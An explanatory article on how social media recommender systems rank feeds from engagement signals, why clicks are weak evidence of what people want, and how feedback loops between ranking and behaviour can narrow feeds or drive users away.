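# User control over feed ranking and the problem of learning preferences from engagement

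## How a feed ranks posts and learns from behaviour

A social media feed is the stream of posts or videos that an app shows when someone opens it. The first feeds mostly listed posts from accounts the user had chosen to follow, newest first. On TikTok, X, Instagram and YouTube, software called a recommender system now chooses what to show. It predicts how each user will respond to each item and puts the items with the best predictions at the top. The predictions are based on engagement, which means anything the platform records a user doing with a post, such as clicking, watching, liking or sharing. Few users tell the system directly what they want to see. It infers their preferences from how they engage with a feed that it put together itself. Researchers disagree about whether a platform can learn what people want this way, and whether people are better off when they can steer the ranking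 themselves.

### From request to ranked feed

X has published much of the code behind its default feed, For You, which makes that feed's steps the easiest to follow. When a user opens the feed, X's servers look up which accounts the user follows and what the user has recently liked, answered or shared. They then gather candidates, the posts that might appear, from two main sources described in the documentation released with the code (X, 2026). The first source is recent posts from followed accounts. The second is a search of everyone else's posts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a user's tastes or a post's characteristics. One neural network computes an embedding from the user's engagement history, and another computes one for every post. For each post, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, then retrieves the posts with the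 highest totals. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words.

In the 2025 version of its code, X ranked about 1,700 candidate posts per request, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). In the August 2026 version, X chooses from a few thousand candidates to fill 35 places, according to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. Other platforms use a similar funnel. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one at a large Chinese short-video platform, which narrows billions of videos to several million candidates and delivers the 10 to 20 best at a time.

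Next comes prediction. For every remaining candidate, X's ranking model estimates how likely this particular user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, click on it or follow its author. It also estimates the unwelcome outcomes: that the user will mark the post "Not Interested", mute or block the author, or report the post. The August 2026 code makes about sixty such predictions per post, including the number of seconds the user will spend looking. A simple formula turns them into one number:

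Score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + …

Each P is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is a weight that sets how much that action counts. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative weights that lower a post's rank. TikTok likewise computes a "prediction score", an estimate of how likely the user is to interact with a video, and shows the videos that score highest.

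X adjusts each post's total score before ranking. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one busy account cannot fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. X then ranks the posts by their adjusted scores, runs a last safety check and sends the feed.

As the user scrolls, the platform records their response to each post. These records affect later rankings in two ways. The platform adds new actions to the user's engagement history, so a later request starts from different data. (X may reuse a scored pool of posts for three minutes, so a quick refresh can return mostly the same posts.) More slowly, the platform retrains its models on many users' logged responses, which changes the predictions even for people who have done nothing new.

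### What the weights decide

Suppose a feed could rank any of three videos first: a bread-making lesson, a clip of a street argument, or a notice about road closures in the user's town. The probabilities below are invented, and the last three columns show the results of applying different weights to the same predictions.

| Video | Watch to end | Like | Share | Score, all weights 1 | Score, like weight 10 | Score, share weight 10 |
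|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread lesson | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.55 | **2.35** | 1.00 |
| Street quarrel | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.02 | **0.87** | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Road closures | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 1.55 | **2.00** |

With equal weights, the quarrel ranks first, because watching is by far the most common of these actions and makes up most of each total. When a like counts ten times as much, the bread lesson ranks first and the quarrel last. A heavy weight on sharing moves the road closures to first place. The user and the model's forecasts are the same in every column.

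*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes predicting reactions as a forecasting task and setting the weights as a judgement by the platform. A platform can check its forecasts against what users do, but it can't use click logs to establish that a share is worth ten likes. Business goals determine the weights at the platform Luo and colleagues studied.

X has changed its ranking weights substantially since 2023, when a predicted reply counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. X published its then-current weights in August 2026, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported, and by then a reply counted 5 and a report minus 234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, and that reports are so rare that their tiny probability needs a huge weight to affect the score at all. Some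 readers therefore erred in concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. By December a like counted 0.708 and the penalty on a predicted "Not Interested" had grown from 43.2 to 55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the latest release by a user, Mick. Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes, a limit of any such release that Bekavac and Mayer point out.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, publicly explained one of these changes in August 2026. He wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest source of ragebait, posts that draw attention by making people angry. Angry replies counted as replies, so the system showed people more of what had angered them. X responded by raising the reply weight for friends' posts; in the published code it goes from 5 to 20 when two people follow each other. Bier said that ragebait then fell sharply, but his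 figure is unpublished. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* says its reporter had not noticed a drop in their own feed, which is also weak evidence.

Adding up the predictions is a separate choice from setting the weights. In a sum, a strong chance of one reaction makes up for the absence of another, so a post can rank highly on predicted likes alone. Li and Gao simulated X's 2023 ranker using posts about the 2024 US election and examined the exposure of posts that link to unreliable sites. Changing the weights barely reduced that exposure relative to reliable sources, and sometimes increased it. A rule that held a post back unless the model predicted enough replies and quotations did reduce it. Li and Gao chose replies and quotations because both take effort, which they treat as a sign of thought. Bier's account casts doubt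 on that, since a post that provokes furious replies would easily pass their test.

### Signals and preferences

Watch time is an implicit signal, meaning behaviour that the system treats as a sign of interest although the user did not intend it as one. Skipping a video is another. With an explicit signal, the user deliberately tells the system what they want, for example by tapping "Not Interested" or typing a request. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, an audit of TikTok's feed controls, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) count a like as explicit. This seems reasonable, though people also like a post to please the friend who wrote it.

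Economists make a related distinction between revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what a person chooses, and stated preferences, which a person reports when asked. Implicit signals provide evidence of revealed preferences, and surveys collect stated ones. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that both are imperfect evidence of what someone wants. People misreport their preferences, and the wording of a question can affect the answer. Choices depend on the options available at the time. If someone is offered two dull videos, the one they watch reveals very little about what they would choose from a larger selection.

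Platforms nevertheless came to rely on implicit signals, partly because they are so plentiful. A typical user of the platform in Luo and colleagues' study receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. Each video fills the screen and starts automatically, so the user must either watch or skip it, which gives the platform about 400 signals a day without asking the user anything. Explicit signals are scarcer, and app design makes them scarcer still. On TikTok, users reach the "Not Interested" button through a long press or the sharing menu, and Kaplan and colleagues suspect that some never find it.

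Implicit signals also predict behaviour well, because past behaviour of the same kind is the closest thing to the behaviour the model has to predict. TikTok (2023) gives more weight to whether a user finishes a long video than to a weak indicator, such as whether the viewer and creator live in the same country. X has gone further by removing every hand-made measure of relevance from its ranking model, which now estimates relevance from the user's engagement history.

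The Chinese platform earns money from advertisements in the feed and from commissions on virtual gifts to live-streamers and goods that creators sell. All of these depend on how much people use the app, and Luo and colleagues call aggregate engagement its central business metric. A ranking that predicts use well therefore benefits the company even when it serves users poorly. The company's and users' interests will often coincide, since people tend to leave services that bore them.

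TikTok's advice to its users fits this design. The company offers new users a list of interests to choose from, and it mentions following accounts and the "Not Interested" button. But it says the best way to curate the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app", which implies that even absent-minded watching is a form of curation.

### Learning about what the feed has not shown

A feed can learn only from how people respond to the items it shows them. If the ranker always showed the items it predicted would do best, it would keep gathering evidence about subjects it already favoured and none about the rest. The standard remedy is exploration, which means showing some items whose appeal is uncertain to learn how people respond. TikTok says it intentionally shows an occasional video outside a user's expressed interests, both to help people discover new subjects and to get a better idea of what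 is popular. X's code can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. That rule mostly tests the post, and learning more about the user would require showing subjects on which the system has little evidence about that person. Both kinds of exploration give an uncertain item a place that a safer one could have filled, so a platform that judges its feed by this week's engagement has a reason to limit them.

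Designers also choose how far ahead a ranking system optimises. Myopic ranking maximises the response to the next item or page only. Long-horizon ranking maximises total engagement over many future steps, so it also counts a video's effect on the rest of the session and on later visits. Suppose a viewer would watch the quarrel clip for a full minute and then close the app in irritation, but would watch the bread lesson for half as long and come back for the next lesson. A myopic ranker would pick the quarrel clip, while a long-horizon ranker would pick the bread lesson. Engineers usually build long-horizon rankers with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. X's published score is myopic in form because it adds up the predicted reactions to a single post, although one of these,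 following the author, bears slightly on future engagement.

Whether or not it is myopic, a ranker of this kind treats behaviour as a measure of taste, even though the system helped produce that behaviour. It chose which videos the user could watch or skip, and its choices last month may have changed what the user enjoys today. When someone watches a tenth quarrel clip to the end, the log does not show whether they always liked quarrels, came to like them through the first nine clips, or had nothing better on the screen, but the next ranking still relies on that log. Ashton and Franklin make the same point about systems that keep retraining on their users, where it becomes hard to tell whether the system has learned about the users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

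## Why a click is weak evidence of what a person wants

Even if a feed had no effect on people's tastes, inferring their preferences from their behaviour could still go wrong. Someone opens an app at eleven at night to watch one bread-making lesson, and at half past twelve they are watching strangers argue in car parks. They put the phone down annoyed with themselves, and the next night they do the same. The platform has recorded two long sessions of almost unbroken viewing, so a ranker that scores videos by predicted engagement will recommend more arguments on the third night.

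Any one of those views might express an impulse, a choice, enjoyment or approval on reflection, and one often occurs without the others. The viewer acts on impulse if a raised voice makes them stop scrolling before they have thought about it. They choose if they notice the time, consider going to bed and decide to stay. They may enjoy the clip while it lasts, whether or not they chose it. They approve on reflection if they still think the next morning that the evening was well spent.

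A viewer may approve of a video about filling in a tax form without enjoying it. A real choice can also disappoint. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes someone who sits in traffic to reach a restaurant that an influencer praised, and leaves wishing they had gone to a café nearby. Any record of the trip would look like a successful recommendation. A click is even weaker evidence of enjoyment, because people click on a headline or thumbnail before they see the content.

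### The premises behind the inference

A platform that infers what people want from what they watch has to assume that they choose what they prefer, that the options they were shown were fair, and that the choice reflects their considered judgement. These assumptions are roughly true of someone buying a sofa, but none of them can be safely made about someone watching videos late at night.

When each video in a feed starts automatically, people can keep watching without deciding to. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) draws on a large body of psychology about automatic behaviour, which people carry out with little conscious thought. Most of this behaviour serves them well, and in familiar surroundings a quick response can be better than a considered one. But it also leads people to do things they would not do if they stopped to think, and an engagement log records both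 kinds of behaviour in the same way.

A click also depends on which options a person was shown. The viewer had one video on the screen and an unknown one after it, so watching the quarrel doesn't show that they preferred it to a bread lesson. The alternative that mattered most, going to sleep, was not in the feed. Even when people can see all the options, the order affects what they pick. Users of search engines click on results near the top of the page even when a lower one answers their question better, because they tend to stop looking early. Researchers measured this "position bias" with eye tracking, and search engineers now allow for it when they learn from clicks. People also explore less than would be good for them, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out, so their past choices understate how much they would like variety.

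The best evidence that Kleinberg and Mullainathan offer on considered judgement is an audit by Agan and colleagues, which compared two Facebook algorithms. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users tend to think before responding to its suggestions. The main feed orders friends' posts, which users react to quickly. In the US, the feed ranked Black friends' posts lower for white users and white friends' posts lower for Black users, even after Agan and colleagues controlled for how much the content interested the user. A second audit, in India, found that the feed ranked Muslim friends' posts much lower for Hindu users. The friend suggestions showed no such pattern.

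Users seemed to value both groups' posts equally when Agan and colleagues asked them. Their answers are weak evidence on their own, since few people would tell a researcher that they care less about their Black friends' posts. In a laboratory experiment, which is harder to dismiss, people who chose under time pressure appeared to show more of the bias.

A defender of revealed preference could argue that the viewer really did prefer another clip to sleep at ten past midnight, and that the regret belongs to a different mood. If so, the viewer has two conflicting preferences, and the platform has recorded only the preference for another clip.

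### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which each user has two conflicting selves, one impulsive and one deliberate, who share a feed. The impulsive self responds only to the current item, and if the item appeals to it, the user automatically moves on to the next one. If the item doesn't appeal, the deliberate self decides whether to stay, taking into account the later items that the impulsive self will make the user watch. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, and the model counts only the benefit to the deliberate self.

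Four quantities determine how a session goes. While the deliberate self is interested, an average item is worth v to it. For each item, the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have done in that time. After each item, the deliberate self stays interested with probability q, and the impulsive self wants another with probability p. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness" and compare it to the pull of one more potato chip.

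The deliberate self's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these brings a net gain of v − W. After that the user would like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two stretches together gives:

Items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

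If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and both numbers are zero. In the table, W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, and only the moreishness rises.

| Moreishness (p) | Expected items watched | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

To a platform that sees only the middle column, the first five rows look like steady progress. Sessions grow by half while the user's benefit shrinks toward zero, and then a slight further increase in moreishness makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero. They connect the sudden drop in engagement with heavy users who announce one day that they are deleting their accounts.

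Longer sessions can also be good for the user. If p stays at zero and q rises from 0.9 to about 0.93, the content holds the deliberate self's interest for longer. The user again watches 14 items but gains 7, compared with a gain of 1 from the 14 items in the table. The platform can't tell from session length which of these outcomes it has caused.

Moreishness is not always harmful either, since gripping content is often better content. Suppose v rises with p, from 1.5 when p is zero towards 1.9 as p approaches 1. The benefit grows from 5 to a peak of 6 when p is 0.5 and the user watches 11 items. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and the user watches nearly 19. A platform that kept adjusting its content to lengthen sessions would push p past 0.5, where the benefit starts to fall.

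Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform in their model aims only to benefit its users. It still goes wrong because it can observe what users do but not what they gain. A browser plug-in designed to help users by re-ranking their feeds would make the same mistake if it too learned from engagement. Advertising income is an additional problem because it gives real platforms a reason to favor long sessions.

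The model is neat partly because it assumes that users forecast their own benefit accurately, and so stop visiting as soon as visits are no longer worthwhile. But the late-night viewer, who expects to stay for ten minutes every time, might keep coming back long after the benefit had turned negative, and the platform would not get even the late warning of a user leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose to treat the deliberate self's wishes as the user's actual preferences. Someone who enjoys an evening of junk content might object to that choice.

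### Inferring mental states from behaviour

Kleinberg and Mullainathan think the same mistake runs through most machine learning on human behaviour. They call a task an "inversion problem" when the goal is to learn about a mental state but the data record only behaviour. They compare this to sonar. A submarine measures how long a sound takes to come back, and physics turns that time into a distance. More echoes would not help without the physics. They think interpreting engagement data requires psychology in the same way.

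They illustrate this with an imaginary "smart" pantry that orders food according to what its owner eats. The owner loves Doritos and can't stop once a bag is open, so they used to keep only a few small bags. The pantry detects that Doritos go quickly and orders larger bags, then more of them. It predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner now eats far more Doritos than they want. Buying small bags was also behaviour, and it reflected the owner's considered view, but the pantry's method gives it no special weight.

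More engagement data can't settle what a person wants. The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* explains that Mindermann and Armstrong proved nobody can work out a person's goals from behaviour alone without knowing how rational the person is. The proof covers even a complete description of how the person would act in every possible situation, because any pattern of behaviour fits many different combinations of goals and ways of deciding. Ninety minutes of watching quarrels fits equally well with a viewer who loves quarrels and pursues what they love, or one who hates quarrels but has poor self-control. Favouring the simpler explanation does not solve the problem either. A platform therefore has to assume something about human weakness that it did not learn from the log.

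Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest arriving at such assumptions by comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. Clicking takes almost no thought, while finishing an article or commenting on it usually takes more. If many people click on a post but few read it to the end, there is reason to doubt that the clicks reflect what they want. Effort is an unreliable guide, though, because people also put effort into angry replies to ragebait on X. Even the most deliberate acts in a log may be partly automatic. To estimate what people would choose after full consideration, a platform would need a mathematical model of how automatic behaviour distorts choice, and psychologists have built few models that precise.

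Surveys are the more practical suggestion. Since a platform can't ask about every post, it can ask some users about some posts, learn how their answers relate to their clicks, and apply the results to similar users and posts. A survey of pantry owners might find that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes hardly mind. The pantry could then respond to an empty bag differently depending on its owner. This works only while the relation between answers and behaviour stays stable.

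Kleinberg and Mullainathan do not expect a perfect method. They point out that correcting for position bias improved search results even though it revealed only a little about what searchers were thinking. They also concede that nobody can measure a person's true preferences, by which they mean what the person would choose with more deliberation. A survey only approximates those preferences, though it does so better than a click.

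### What users say about the posts they are shown

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined how far clicks differ from users' considered answers on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The journal PNAS Nexus published the final version in 2025.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order, and said for each tweet, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

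Users preferred the algorithm's selection to the newest tweets, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, a very small difference relative to how widely the ratings spread. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest ones. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed.

The algorithm had a larger effect on the tone of what people saw. The tweets it selected expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). Readers felt angrier after reading them (0.27), but also slightly happier (0.12). The participants judged the tone themselves, and Milli and colleagues got similar results when they asked the language model GPT-4 the same questions about the tweets.

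Engagement may still be a useful signal despite these findings, and the small positive difference overall is mild evidence that it is. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and people who answer the same questions about twenty tweets may grow tired and careless. Comparing the algorithm with the newest tweets from followed accounts also assumes that users freely chose whom to follow, but Twitter's ranking had already influenced whom they came across and followed.

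Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all the improvement came from leaving out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets with less hostility towards opponents greatly reduced such attacks without making the feed more one-sided.

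Agan and colleagues had found the reverse on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference brought users more posts from friends of another race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose, whereas racial bias in a feed is more automatic. Another possible explanation is that the pool of tweets was small and engagement ranking had picked about half of it, so users may have had few civil tweets from political opponents to choose from.

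In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied news preferences among young American adults. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. Half of the posts came from low-quality sources, such as untrustworthy or highly partisan outlets. Participants then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but in the timed feed they engaged with both kinds about equally.

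This result is weaker than it sounds. Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people whose words and behaviour conflicted, so they excluded the four who showed no conflict. Their final sample of 20 can't show how common the conflict is. The threshold was also easy to meet, because participants only had to engage with low-quality news after giving that kind of post one coin or none, and someone who spread ten coins evenly over eight posts would have given most of them one coin. Participants' survey comments about their own feeds are more informative about what engagement can mean. One participant had liked a post about a conspiracy theory and then received a flood of similar posts they didn't want.

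In the interviews that followed the survey, participants put together a feed from 15 posts for an imagined person. On average, these feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly assembled feeds did. They also mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement ranking did, which is hard to reconcile with the one-sidedness that Milli and colleagues found. But choosing for an imagined person encourages people to pick what they think others ought to read, and they may hold others' reading to a higher standard than their own.

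### When stated preferences are wrong

Replacing clicks with survey answers would introduce different errors, because people like to appear well informed and fair-minded, to themselves as well as to researchers. Kim and colleagues used imagined readers partly to avoid this bias, and they left labels such as "divisive content" out of their survey for the same reason.

People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see more tweets like this one, while Kim and colleagues asked about an *ideal* feed, which encourages people to describe their aspirations. Neither question is the correct one, and the same person could honestly answer them differently.

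People are also poor at predicting what they will want. Someone may sign up for documentaries on Sunday and be too tired to follow one on Thursday evening. In that case, the skipped documentaries are better evidence of what they want than the sign-up. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said that a person might feel liberal on some days and not on others. Two others wanted to build trustworthy feeds but did not know the news outlets well enough to recognise which posts belonged in them, and ended up with feeds much like an engagement ranking.

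One remedy for flattering answers is to require people to give something up for them, and a pair of studies of young women on TikTok leads up to such a test. Solheim and Wang (2024), in *Social Media, Body Image, and Economic Decisions*, registered a field experiment with 875 planned participants. They randomly assigned half of the women to watch videos by plus-size creators and the rest to two control groups, and surveyed them over eight weeks. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a funder, the hope was that these videos would broaden the women's idea of beauty and improve their well-being.

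In *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, the registration of their next study, Solheim and Wang (2026) report, without figures, that TikTok's algorithm responded to women's interest in body-positive videos by suggesting more weight-loss content. People who watch one kind of video may often watch the other, leading a system that learns from engagement to treat the two as similar even though they give women opposite messages about whether to change their bodies. The women may also have lingered on weight-loss clips when these appeared.

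Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral researcher at Cornell, told Tech Policy Press in *Addressing the Cursed Equilibrium of Social Media Algorithms* that while she was struggling with an eating disorder, Instagram constantly showed her posts about food and exercise when she was looking for entertainment. This is a single case, and her own behaviour may have influenced what she was shown, but if so, the app was treating a symptom of her illness as a preference.

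Solheim and Wang designed their follow-up to test whether people skip videos they would pay to avoid. They planned to recruit at least 1,000 women aged 18 to 26 and ask each how much she would pay to keep certain kinds of video, including weight-loss and body-positive ones, out of a stream she was about to watch. A small fraction of these choices would take effect, giving participants a reason to answer truthfully. Each woman would then spend up to ten minutes with a stream of 40 videos, free to skip or replay any of them. Just over half would get a mixture of all kinds, and the rest would get neutral videos alone, neutral and body-positive videos, or neutral and weight-loss videos.

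If women watch the weight-loss videos that they offered money to avoid, that would be direct evidence that watch time misrepresents what they want. If they skip the videos promptly, behaviour is a better signal than its critics suppose, at least for this kind of content. Payment can't make anyone better at predicting what will upset them, but the study also measures mood and body image after the viewing, which could show whether the women who offered the most to avoid weight-loss videos feel worse after seeing them. The registry gives 30 June 2026 as the end date and lists no results.

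## How ranking and behaviour feed each other

A platform's rankings help determine what users click, and those clicks then train the next ranking. This feedback loop would be a problem even if the platform could interpret every click correctly. Discussions of "filter bubbles" often conflate three versions of it.

In the evidence loop, the system learns only about what it shows. In the taste loop, exposure changes the person, so that after a month of seeing street quarrels in the feed, they may enjoy quarrels more than before. In the audience loop, nobody's taste changes, but people whom the feed serves badly leave, and the system keeps learning from those who stay. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) also treats the loop that changes a user's opinions separately from the one that changes who remains on the platform.

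A feed can become one-sided because the system lacks evidence of users' other interests, because their tastes have changed, or because some users have deleted the app. These causes need different remedies. Showing more variety supplies the missing evidence, but it may do little for tastes that have already changed, and it can't reach people who have deleted the app.

### Two ways for a feed to narrow

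Take a viewer whose feed is half quarrels and half bread lessons. The viewer clicks on 11% of the quarrels and 10% of the bread lessons, and neither rate ever changes. The platform sets each topic's share of the next round by its share of the clicks in the last one. In a round of 1,000 videos, 500 quarrels bring 55 clicks and 500 bread lessons bring 50, so quarrels get 55/105 of the next round, or 52.4%. They now have more places as well as a slightly higher click rate, and the odds of quarrels to bread grow by the same factor each time:

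New odds = old odds × (11% ÷ 10%) = old odds × 1.1

After 24 rounds the odds are 1.1²⁴, or about 9.8 to 1, and the feed is 91% quarrels, even though the viewer still likes quarrels only slightly more than bread.

Now suppose the viewer likes both topics equally, clicking on 10% of each, and the feed starts with 55% quarrels and 45% bread. If tastes stayed fixed, these shares would not change. But suppose exposure raises the quarrel click rate by 5% of its current value before each round, while the rate for bread remains at 10%. The ratio of quarrels to bread then grows by a factor of 1.05 in the first round, 1.05² in the second and so on. After ten rounds it has grown by a factor of 1.05⁵⁵, and quarrels make up about 95% of the feed.

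| Rounds completed | Quarrel share, fixed tastes | Quarrel click rate | Quarrel share, changing tastes | Quarrel click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% | 55% | 10% |
| 5 | 62% | 11% | 72% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 72% | 11% | 95% | 16.3% |
| 24 | 91% | 11% | over 99.9% | 32% |

The second viewer has undergone an induced preference shift, a change in what a user wants that is caused by what the system showed them. Such a shift is not necessarily manipulative. Anyone who saw only the two final feeds would think both viewers love quarrel clips. The click rate per video shown distinguishes the viewers in this simple example, but in a real log a rising rate could also result from the system finding better quarrel clips.

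The fixed-taste feed narrows partly because the platform counts clicks without allowing for how often it showed each topic. De Pasquale and colleagues call this problem exposure bias, because a missing click may reflect a lack of exposure rather than a lack of interest. Dividing clicks by showings corrects it, as long as the system keeps showing some of each topic. If bread lessons drop out altogether, the system has no data from which to calculate their click rate. The viewer's interest in them becomes latent demand, which exists but goes undetected because the system hasn't shown the matching content. Correct rates wouldn't guarantee a varied feed either. Given the true rates of 11% and 10%, a ranker that always chose the topic with the higher rate would show only quarrels.

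Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, simulated the evidence loop with film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset. Their program recommended films, assumed that each user watched them and gave exactly the predicted rating, and retrained on the result. The simulated users' tastes therefore could not change, and the system was in effect learning from its own predictions. The average distance between recommended films, measured across 1,128 descriptive tags such as "futuristic" and "scenic", fell from 6.75 to 6.30 in ten rounds. This drop of about 7% is modest but far too consistent to be chance. Altering one user's ratings to widen that user's recommendations made no significant difference, even when Noordeh and colleagues added high ratings for films unlike any in the user's history.

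A system's record of someone's taste can also change when their taste hasn't. In a simulation described in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), women's profiles came to resemble those of the whole user population, which men dominated. Men had rated more films, so the system tended to recommend films that men had rated, and it then added those films to the women's profiles.

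### When the audience changes

Suppose that 550 of a platform's 1,000 users prefer posts about quarrels and 450 prefer posts about bread. The feed favours quarrels, so each month a tenth of the remaining users who prefer bread leave. After ten months only 157 of them are left, and the share of users who prefer quarrels has risen from 55% to 78%, even though no individual's taste has changed.

New arrivals don't necessarily restore the balance. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models a platform where the number of users of each type stops changing once arrivals equal departures. That number is then the arrivals in each period divided by the fraction of users who leave. If 100 people of each type join every month, and 5% of one type and 20% of the other leave, the platform ends up with 2,000 of the first type and 500 of the second. Recruitment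 can make the imbalance worse if newcomers resemble existing users. In a simulation based on that assumption in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), one of the two groups ends up as 8.9% of the platform.

Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Stay or Stray* when a minority group leaves completely. In their model, the system predicts which of two groups each visitor belongs to and recommends accordingly. The visitor's group visits more often after correct predictions and less often after wrong ones. The system retrains quickly, while people change their habits slowly. Since it minimises its average error, it mainly fits whichever group visits most.

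If the two groups look similar enough to the system, the minority starts to drift away once the majority's share passes a threshold. When both groups visit equally often and have equally distinctive features, the threshold is 1/(1 + c), where c measures how alike the groups look to the system and equals 1 if they look identical. The majority must exceed two thirds if c is 0.5, but 53% is enough if c is 0.9. The threshold also falls as the minority visits less, so a decline that has started tends to continue. Both groups can stay if they look different enough, and in the model at least one always stays.

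Shashidhar and colleagues, some of whom work at Amazon Music, compared the model with logs of about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Listeners with niche tastes were disproportionately likely to leave, as were people whose preferences the system matched poorly. This correlation fits the audience loop, but niche listeners may also have left because another service had more of their music. In their experiments, balancing the system's accuracy across the two groups reduced the bias.

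### Interests that run to extremes

In the two-topic example, taste grew by 5% a round because the example stipulated it. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked what conditions would make interests run away like this. The researchers, then at DeepMind, gave a simulated user a numerical interest in each item, positive for liking and negative for disliking. The higher the interest, the more likely a click. A click raises the interest by a small step, δ, and an ignored recommendation lowers it by the same step. If p is the chance of a click, the average change each time the item appears is:

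Expected change in interest = δ × (2p − 1)

At an interest of zero, the click probability p is 50% and the expected change is zero, but this balance is unstable. At an interest of 1, p is 73%, so interest tends to rise. At 3, p is 95%, so interest rises almost every time. Below zero, the same process pushes interest down. Even if the user starts out indifferent, a few chance clicks will eventually push their interest up or down.

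Jiang and colleagues call interests "degenerate" when they move arbitrarily far from where they began. The degeneracy is strong if interests stay away, rather than swinging back repeatedly as they may in the weak form. Weak degeneracy needs only some chance that interest will rise further whenever it is above a certain level, and some chance that it will fall further whenever it is below. It becomes strong if each step has a maximum size and the average push away from the middle never fades.

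These conditions are assumptions about people and won't hold for every interest. If a joke becomes less funny each time someone hears it, a click lowers their interest and moves it back towards the middle. Jiang and colleagues also analyse a simpler model in which interest can settle at a stable level however often the item appears. They conclude that a recommender can speed up or slow down a runaway interest, but whether it runs away at all depends mainly on the user.

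A simulation tested how much the recommender matters by showing a user five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. A system that knew the user's current interests exactly and always showed the top five drove interests to extremes faster than systems that had to learn them. The user was most likely to click on those five items, and the clicks raised the user's interest in them, so they stayed in the top five. A less accurate system spreads its recommendations more widely, so it reinforces each interest less. Interests drifted fastest under a system that knew which ones would grow fastest and showed those items. That system also collected the most clicks in the long run, so platforms that optimise for long-term engagement may have an incentive to encourage such drift.

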